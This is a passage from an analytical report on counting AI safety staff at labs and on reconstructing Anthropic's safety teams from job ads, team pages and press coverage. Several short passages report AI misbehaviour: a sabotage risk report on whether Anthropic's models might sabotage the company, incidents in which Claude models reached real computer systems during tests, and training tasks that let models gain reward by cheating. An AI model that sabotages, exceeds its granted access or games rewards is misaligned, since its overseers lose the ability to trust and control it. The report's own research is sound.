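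McAleese gave two reasons for the change. First, he had found more organizations, which supports the commenter, since a list that was incomplete in 2022 was probably still incomplete in 2025. Second, he had changed the model. In the 2022 version, each organization started with one FTE and grew in a straight line to its current size. In the newer version, each organization has its current size in every year since it was founded. This alone would raise the figures for 2016, even if the earlier list had missed nobody. The total is probably too low, but the revisions are weak evidence that it is too low by as much as half.

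The newer model also makes the data useless for tracking growth at a single lab. It lists Google DeepMind as having 30 safety staff in every year since its founding in 2010, even though the company's main safety team nearly doubled between the start of 2023 and August 2024. The 21% annual growth that McAleese reports for technical FTEs comes from new organizations joining the list. One commenter compared it with growth of perhaps 30% to 40% a year in the number of people making AI more capable. That comparison could understate the safety field's growth, because the 21% leaves out all hiring by organizations that already existed.

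### Why 16 and 200 do not show growth

There are now three figures for OpenAI:

| Date | Source | Estimate | Who is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | About 16 people | Staff working on AGI safety |
| September 2025 | McAleese | 15 FTEs | Full-time technical safety teams |
| March 2026 | Mentat | Roughly 200 people | Not stated |

It would be wrong to conclude from the first and last rows alone that OpenAI's safety staff had grown more than twelvefold in 19 months, or from the first two alone that it had stopped growing.

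The count of 16 that Kokotajlo gave Fortune left out people who worked on the safety of current models. If Mentat's 200 came from Glass.ai, it includes those people and others who worked on security or users' mental health. OpenAI already had staff doing some of this work in August 2024, so a broad count that month would have been higher than 16. To take two invented figures, if the broad count had been 100, OpenAI's safety staff doubled by March 2026, but if it had been 250, the staff shrank by a fifth. Measuring growth requires counts that use the same definition at both dates, and no public source provides them for OpenAI.

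The agreement between 16 and 15 isn't strong evidence either. The two figures use slightly different definitions and are 13 months apart. McAleese may also have seen Kokotajlo's number, which had been public for a year, before making his own guess.

McAleese's count of 40 people working on safety at Anthropic and Glass.ai's count of 119 are less than six months apart. If the safety teams had grown at the same steady pace as the company, 40 people would have become about 64 by March 2026. Growth therefore explains less than a third of the gap, and the rest must come from differences in definitions or methods, or from errors in one of the counts.

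### One lab under three definitions

An invented lab with 2,000 employees shows how much the definition matters on its own.

| Work | Long-term alignment research | All safety research | All safety and misuse work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability for future models | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | – | 30 | 30 |
| Making current models safer | – | 50 | 50 |
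| Building filters and monitoring systems | – | – | 70 |
| Investigating abusive accounts | – | – | 110 |
| **Total** | **40** | **120** | **300** |
| **Share of employees** | **2%** | **6%** | **15%** |

The largest total is 7.5 times the smallest because the definitions differ, and none of the counts is mistaken. If one newspaper used the narrow definition one year and another used the broad one the next, readers comparing the two figures would think the lab had hired many safety staff, even if it had hired no one.

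Part-time work widens the range. Suppose another 60 engineers each spend one day a week on safety. They add 12 FTEs, so the broad total becomes 312 FTEs, or 360 people by headcount. This may be part of what Anthropic meant when it said that safety was spread across its teams. An outsider can find far fewer safety staff than a lab's description suggests, even if both are acting in good faith.

The denominator also matters. If 800 of the lab's 2,000 employees are technical staff, the 120 safety researchers are 15% of the technical staff. The lab could therefore say that 15% of its staff work on safety and mean either 120 people or 300.

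Kokotajlo's count is closest to the first column. McAleese's is probably between the first and the second, since he counted full-time technical teams but not people who work on safety occasionally. Glass.ai's definition includes some of the third.

### Estimating the people on neither list

Even with a fixed definition, a count will miss people who don't show up in public sources. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many are marked. If half of the second batch are marked, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish.

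The same method works with two lists of names. All the numbers in this example are invented. An outsider finds 60 of a lab's safety researchers in the author lists of papers and 50 on professional profiles, and 30 people are on both lists. The paper list therefore includes 30 of the 50 people with profiles, or 60%. If it also includes 60% of the whole group, then the 60 names are 60% of the total, which must be about 100. In general,

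N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

where *N* is the total, *n₁* and *n₂* are the lengths of the two lists, and *m* is the number of people on both. Here it is 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100.

| | Has a profile | No profile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a paper | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Wrote no paper | 20 | 20 (estimated) | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The outsider has found 80 different people, and the formula adds 20 whom nobody has seen.

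Chance alone makes the answer uncertain. The usual approximation for the standard error is

√(n₁ × n₂ × (n₁ − m) × (n₂ − m) ÷ m³)

which comes to about 8 here, so a 95% range would run from roughly 84 to 116. Small teams are much harder. With lists of six and five names and three people on both, the estimate is 10. If the outsider overlooks one of the three matches, it becomes 15.

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. That is doubtful for papers and profiles, because people who want to be known tend to have both. Suppose the lab also employs 50 safety engineers who never publish and, for security reasons, have no profiles. Neither list changes, so the formula still gives 100, but the true number is 150. The paper list includes 60% of the people with profiles but only 40% of all safety staff, and the formula uses the first percentage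 as if it were the second. Whenever people on one list are more likely than average to be on the other, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low.

The way an outsider builds the lists can create the same problem. A profile list made by looking up people named on papers contains only people from the paper list. If 30 of the 60 people on the paper list have profiles, then *n₂* and *m* are both 30 and the formula gives 60 × 30 ÷ 30 = 60, as if the paper list included the whole group. The profile list has to come from a separate search that ignores the papers.

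Other mistakes make the estimate too high. The outsider may not recognize that "Kate Lee" on a paper is "Katherine Lee" on LinkedIn. If this happens with six of the 30 people on both lists, the estimate rises from 100 to 125. Including visiting fellows also raises it. If 12 of the 60 authors were fellows who never joined the lab, the correct calculation is 48 × 50 ÷ 30 = 80. Authors who have since left the lab also need to be removed, because both lists should describe the same group on the same date.

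A third source can help check the result. The outsider's two lists cover 80 people, so if the total is 100, the lists should include about 16 of any 20 safety researchers from an unrelated source, such as a staff petition. If the lists include only 10, the true total is probably closer to 160. This new figure would also be rough, because a petition overrepresents people who are willing to sign things.

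Someone with Glass.ai's 119 names for Anthropic could test that figure the same way, by checking how many of the current Anthropic staff who write its safety papers are on the list. If only half were, the total would be closer to 240, and probably higher, because published authors should be among the easiest people for Glass.ai to find.

### How to state an estimate

An estimate is only usable by someone else if it comes with its definition, as-of date, range and method. For the invented lab, a complete statement would be:

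On 30 June 2026, about 100 people worked full time on safety research at the lab, not counting product safeguards or abuse investigations. The estimate comes from the overlap between 18 months of author lists and a separate search of professional profiles. Sampling error alone gives a range of 84 to 116, and the true number is probably higher because some staff have neither papers nor profiles.

The date given for an estimate of how many people work on safety should be the date of the data. At Anthropic's average growth rate, two-month-old profiles would omit about 15% of the current staff.

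A good estimate of how many people work on AI safety can have a wide range. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, estimated in 2023 that about 400 people worldwide worked directly on reducing the chance of an AI catastrophe. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* gives a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000, and puts the number of people in supporting roles at about 800 more. McAleese's 2022 post lists four estimates from that year with central figures from about 100 to 300, so most of them probably looked more precise on their own than they did side by side.

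## A worked reconstruction of Anthropic's safety teams

An outsider can map Anthropic's teams as of 30 November 2026 from public sources alone. The six candidates for inclusion are Alignment Science, Interpretability, the Frontier Red Team, Safeguards, Societal Impacts and Model Welfare. The map can show where people missing from Glass.ai's count of 119 might work, but it can't supply the safety headcount that Anthropic declined to give Bloomberg.

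### An outside map from 2025

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers the year to 30 November 2025. Its entry for each large lab lists safety teams, some safety staff, and usually selected publications. The reviewers warn that they are not specialists in most of what they cover and spent only about two hours on each entry.

The entries do not list comparable things. OpenAI's lists both teams, such as Alignment and Preparedness, and the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board. Google DeepMind's lists seven units, one of which is a working group, and no leaders. xAI's lists two teams, nominally focused on misuse, while Meta's describes safety as "integrated into" research on making models more capable. Ranking the labs by number of teams would mostly measure how finely the reviewers had divided each one.

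Anthropic's entry lists 13 teams. Eleven have a named leader, Alignment Mitigations has a name followed by a question mark, and Safeguards has only a question mark. The question marks make the other names somewhat more credible, because they suggest that the reviewers flagged what they were unsure of.

Newer pages support some of the 13 better than others.

| Team in the 2025 review | Newer evidence | Decision |
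|---|---|---|
| Scalable Alignment, Alignment Evals, Control, Alignment Stress-Testing | Job ads from 2026 list the same or similar subjects under Alignment Science | Keep as parts of Alignment |
| Character | Alignment's page describes work on Claude's persona | Keep the work under Alignment |
| Interpretability | Has its own page in November 2026 | Keep |
| Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts | On Anthropic's list of research teams in November 2026 | Keep |
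| Safeguards | Anthropic's research page mentions it in December 2025 | Keep |
| Trust and Safety | No newer page uses the name, and Safeguards does similar work | Treat as part of Safeguards |
| Model Welfare | Job ads from 2026 list it as a subject under Alignment Science | Keep the work, leave the team open |
| Model Psychiatry, Alignment Mitigations | No newer page uses the names | Leave out |

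Anthropic has not necessarily closed a team whose name is left out. The reviewers list Jack Lindsey as the leader of Model Psychiatry, and he was an author of interpretability papers in 2025, so his team may be part of Interpretability.

### Anthropic's own list

Anthropic's *Research* page, in a copy from 29 December 2025, listed Interpretability, Alignment, Societal Impacts and the Frontier Red Team as its four research teams. By late November 2026 the list had grown to seven with the addition of Economics, Engineering and Science, so its growth doesn't show that Anthropic added safety teams.

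Safeguards and Model Welfare are on neither list. The December list evidently omits some existing teams, because the same page described Societal Impacts as working closely with the Policy and Safeguards teams. Safeguards' absence is therefore very weak evidence that the team didn't exist.

The November date is approximate. The saved copies of the pages for Alignment and for Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* both date from 24 November, but one lists 25 posts for Societal Impacts and the other lists 30. At least one page was therefore out of date when someone saved it, so 24 November is only the latest date that either page could describe.

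Anthropic's team pages are good evidence of what each team is responsible for. Anthropic says Interpretability tries to explain models' behavior and find problems that are hard to see from outside, such as a model whose stated reasoning differs from what it is doing. Alignment trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and tests whether it stays that way. The Frontier Red Team studies what the newest models can do and what this means for cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems.

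### Blogs and job ads

Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* introduces its writers as "Anthropic's Alignment Science team". A copy from 9 August 2026 lists 19 posts for the first seven months of the year, including at least one each month. This is good evidence of an active team, although some of the research must have begun in 2025. The list has no author names, so it does not show who was on the team.

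Anthropic says the Frontier Red Team's blog carries research from that team and "occasionally other teams", so the blog's name does not prove which team wrote a given post.

The same job ad for alignment researchers survives in three copies:

- 9 January 2026, on Anthropic's website. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* offered $315,000 to $340,000.
- 12 March 2026, on the company's Greenhouse job board. Anthropic had raised the pay to between $350,000 and $500,000.
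- 30 June 2026, on another job board. The title was now *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment*, but the text still described a job "on Alignment Science".

Anthropic's research page had already called the team "Alignment" in December 2025, so the new title doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic renamed or merged the team in the spring. Alignment may also be a larger unit that includes Alignment Science. Anthropic's November page describes two kinds of work, "alignment training" and "evaluation and oversight", and only the second closely resembles the work in the ad.

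All three copies list the same seven subjects for Alignment Science, including Safeguards Research and Model Welfare. Their text is identical, so they count as one source. Some of it is old, because in June 2026 the ad still referred applicants to the Claude 4 system card, although Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 by February. However, someone changed the pay in the ad between January and March, and could have removed any badly wrong subject then.

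Anthropic's job ad *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team, Autonomy* adds a subteam to the reconstruction. It describes a 2026 focus on highly autonomous, self-improving AI systems, especially those that can act in the physical world.

*Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, reports that the company was hiring 32 safety and security specialists in July. These were job openings, so they do not change the reconstruction.

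### A risk report and a talk

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on whether its own models might sabotage it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) has four authors and separately credits Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger with an internal review.

That credit matches an earlier talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, in which Hubinger introduced himself as the team's leader and explained that the company's safety framework now required an internal review. A leader might exaggerate his own team's mandate, but the report shows Hubinger doing this kind of work on a particular document. The report is weaker evidence about the rest of the team, since it does not list which team Ziegler was on.

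Four of the report's six contributors are among the 23 people whom Arb Research names at Anthropic. *Introducing Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team*, a summary of the company's February 2025 announcement, names ten members, but only one of them, Euan Ong, is on Arb Research's list. Arb Research never claimed that the list was complete, and some of the ten may have left or moved by the end of 2025. Still, an outsider who used the list to judge the relative size of teams would badly underestimate the Safeguards Research Team.

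Neither group can go on a map of late 2026 without a newer source for each person. The map therefore names no ordinary members.

### Five articles about one resignation

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic on 9 February 2026, and press reports described his job differently. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* calls him head of AI safety in the headline but leader of the safeguards research team in the text. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk* calls him the Safeguards lead in its headline. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) describes him as a safety researcher.

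Defining the terms resolves this conflict. The February 2025 announcement names Sharma as leader of the Safeguards Research Team, which worked on defenses against misuse and looked for weaknesses in them. Safeguards as a whole is much broader. Anthropic described it in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), and the version in C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude* lists experts in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. Sharma led one research team within Safeguards, and "safety researcher" is also accurate, if vague.

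This also clears up an apparent inconsistency in Arb Research's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*. Its safeguards page lists Sharma first among the people in the field, while its Anthropic entry has a question mark for the leader of Safeguards. These can both be right if somebody else led the wider unit. The map still marks that leader as unknown.

The coverage of Sharma's departure should be treated as a single piece of evidence about conditions at Anthropic, because all of it draws on his farewell letter. NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) reproduces the X post in which he shared the letter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of safeguards research warns of declining company values on departure* quotes him as having seen pressure to set aside what matters most "within myself, within the organization" and in society at large. Semafor described the pressure as falling on the safety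 team alone, which makes the remark sound like one department's complaint against the rest of the company.

Suppose a reader gives even odds to the claim that commercial pressure had weakened Anthropic's safety work, and thinks a letter like Sharma's twice as likely if the claim is true. The letter raises her confidence to 67%. If she treated the five articles as independent reports, she would double her odds five times and reach 97%. (The odds are invented.)

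Another researcher resigned in September and accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". The company replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Neither comment is evidence of how the teams are organized.

### Where Safeguards Research belongs

Sources also conflict about the place of Sharma's former team, and here neither dates nor definitions help.

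The job ads list Safeguards Research among the subjects of Alignment Science, and Anthropic announced the team on the Alignment Science Blog. This suggests that Sharma's successor, if he has one, reports to someone in Alignment. But the team's name suggests that it belongs to Safeguards, which Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* treats as separate from Alignment. In the roadmap, Safeguards works to prevent dangerous use of the models, while Alignment works to prevent the models from causing harm on their own. Most of the team's published work, such as filters that block dangerous requests, fits Safeguards better.

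The application form for the March ad included a question about which teams or projects interested candidates most. Anthropic may therefore have used one ad to recruit for several teams, including some outside Alignment. If so, the list of subjects describes a shared pool of applicants and is poor evidence of a reporting line. The team could also have moved after the company first wrote the list. The ad's text did not change when Sharma left, so it is also weak evidence that the team survived his departure.

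Machine-learning researchers can join Safeguards without joining this team. In the post *Come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, a staff member invited them to apply for several roles, with no safety experience required. A researcher who lists "Safeguards" on her profile could therefore be on this team or elsewhere in Safeguards.

Model Welfare, which studies whether AI systems might have interests that matter morally, presents a similar problem. Arb Research lists it as a team led by Kyle Fish, while the ads list it as a subject of Alignment Science. Both descriptions would fit a small team within Alignment.

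### The Anthropic Institute

The best evidence of a reporting line concerns the Frontier Red Team and Societal Impacts. In March 2026 Anthropic announced that it was bringing them together with Economic Research in a new Anthropic Institute under Jack Clark, a co-founder who became Head of Public Benefit. The company's page is undated, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the announcement on 11 March. The article relays Anthropic's own account, so it is not independent support. It also describes the Frontier Red Team as responsible for cybersecurity risks, which are only part of the team's work as described on Anthropic's pages.

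The announcement does not mention Graham and Ganguli, whom Arb Research names as the leaders of the two teams. They may report to Clark, or he may have changed the leadership since. In November, Anthropic's list of research teams still put both teams beside Alignment and Interpretability, not under the Institute. This is weak evidence of another reorganization, because a website can sort research by subject regardless of who manages it.

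The sizes are less certain. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* reports that the Institute launched with around 30 people from all three teams. 1440, citing Fortune, puts the Frontier Red Team at about 15 researchers but does not date the figure. The two figures are compatible if the other two teams had about 15 people between them. But Anthropic said in March that it was expanding all three teams. At the company's average growth rate to September, 30 people in March would have become about 60 by the end of November.

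### The 150 reassigned engineers

*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published by Anthropic on 31 August 2026, describes a company-wide effort to improve its security. Anthropic wrote that it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that researchers had rotated out of model training to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work.

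According to Anthropic's statement, the effort began in early April, and most teams had met the criteria by early summer. The company did not report the first of the summer's incidents, in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during tests, until 30 July, so the secondment of engineers was not a response to them. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* implied that it was, reporting that the company "is seconding" the engineers. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* correctly described the reassignment as temporary and part of an earlier effort.

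The 150 engineers do not belong in a safety headcount for November 2026. Most had probably gone back to building products by then, and keeping a service online or customers' data private is not AI safety work under most definitions. Adding them to Glass.ai's count of 119 would more than double it, to 269.

A count for the spring is harder. The Frontier Safety Roadmap includes security among the areas where Anthropic most needs to improve, so the company could reasonably count the engineers who protected its models from theft. It has not published how many of the 150 did this. Even if all of them did, and each stayed for three months, their contribution averaged over the year would be

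150 × 3 ÷ 12 = 37.5 FTE

There is a stronger case for including the researchers who moved to safeguards in a spring count, but Anthropic did not say how many there were. The effort also took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Some safety researchers may have had to drop their projects as a result, and outsiders cannot calculate the net effect on safety work.

The statement is more useful for finding gaps in the reconstruction. Anthropic wrote that its "environment quality and monitoring teams" had rebuilt the system that supplies training tasks to its models. During a freeze that began in April and lasted about a month, the company flagged more than 10% of those tasks for faults. Some let a model earn rewards by cheating, which Anthropic considers a major cause of dangerous behavior. None of the six candidates obviously covers this work, and a search for "safety"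 or "alignment" in job titles would probably miss the people who do it.

### The finished map

The percentages below are rough judgments of how likely it is that each claim was true on 30 November 2026. Evidence counts as independent only if it does not come from Anthropic or repeat the company's account.

| Claim | Kind of claim | Best source | As-of date | Independent support | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
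| Anthropic has an alignment team | Existence | Anthropic's team page | 24 November 2026 | METR reviewed the 2025 sabotage report | 99% |
| Interpretability studies how models work internally | Existence and remit | Anthropic's team page | 27 November 2026 | None | 99% |
| The Frontier Red Team studies cybersecurity and autonomous systems | Remit | Anthropic's team page | 24 November 2026 | Fortune, through 1440, on cybersecurity | 97% |
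| Safeguards works to prevent misuse | Existence and remit | Anthropic's post | 12 August 2025 | None | 95% |
| Some teams check training tasks for faults | Existence and remit | Anthropic's statement | 31 August 2026 | None | 90% |
| The Frontier Red Team and Societal Impacts are under Jack Clark | Reporting line | Anthropic's announcement | 11 March 2026 | None | 85% |
| The Safeguards Research Team still exists | Existence | Anthropic's job ad | 30 June 2026 | None | 75% |
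| Safeguards Research reports to Alignment | Reporting line | Anthropic's job ad | 30 June 2026 | None | Unsettled |
| Model Welfare is a separate team | Existence | Arb Research | 30 November 2025 | None | Unsettled |
| The Frontier Red Team has about 15 researchers | Size | Fortune, through 1440 | Undated | None | Unsettled |

Most rows have no independent support because nearly everything public about these teams comes from Anthropic. That is a small problem for the teams' names and responsibilities, but it would be a serious one for claims about their authority. The map has no row for which team can delay a release.

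### When to revise it

Anyone updating this reconstruction should first check for news about leaders. If Anthropic names a new head of Safeguards Research, that person's title or manager may show where the team belongs. If Clark's job changes, the reporting line of the Frontier Red Team and Societal Impacts would need to be checked again. In March, the Institute was also preparing teams on forecasting AI progress and on how AI will interact with the legal system, and whoever updates the reconstruction will have to decide whether each team's work counts as safety.

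A change to a job ad is useful evidence about team structure when it alters the description of the team, not just the job title or salary. Separate ads for Model Welfare and Safeguards Research, each with its own team description, would be stronger evidence that the two are separate teams than the shared list is.

Another security emergency could lead to another reassignment, and the first thing to look for is the planned return date. Anthropic said in August that it planned to work with METR on an independent review of the summer's incidents. If the review describes who noticed the problems and who stopped the tests, it could provide the map's first evidence about authority.

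Even if none of these events happens, the map needs a full check by the end of May 2027. If Anthropic keeps growing at its recent rate, about 39% of its employees at that point will have joined after the map's date.
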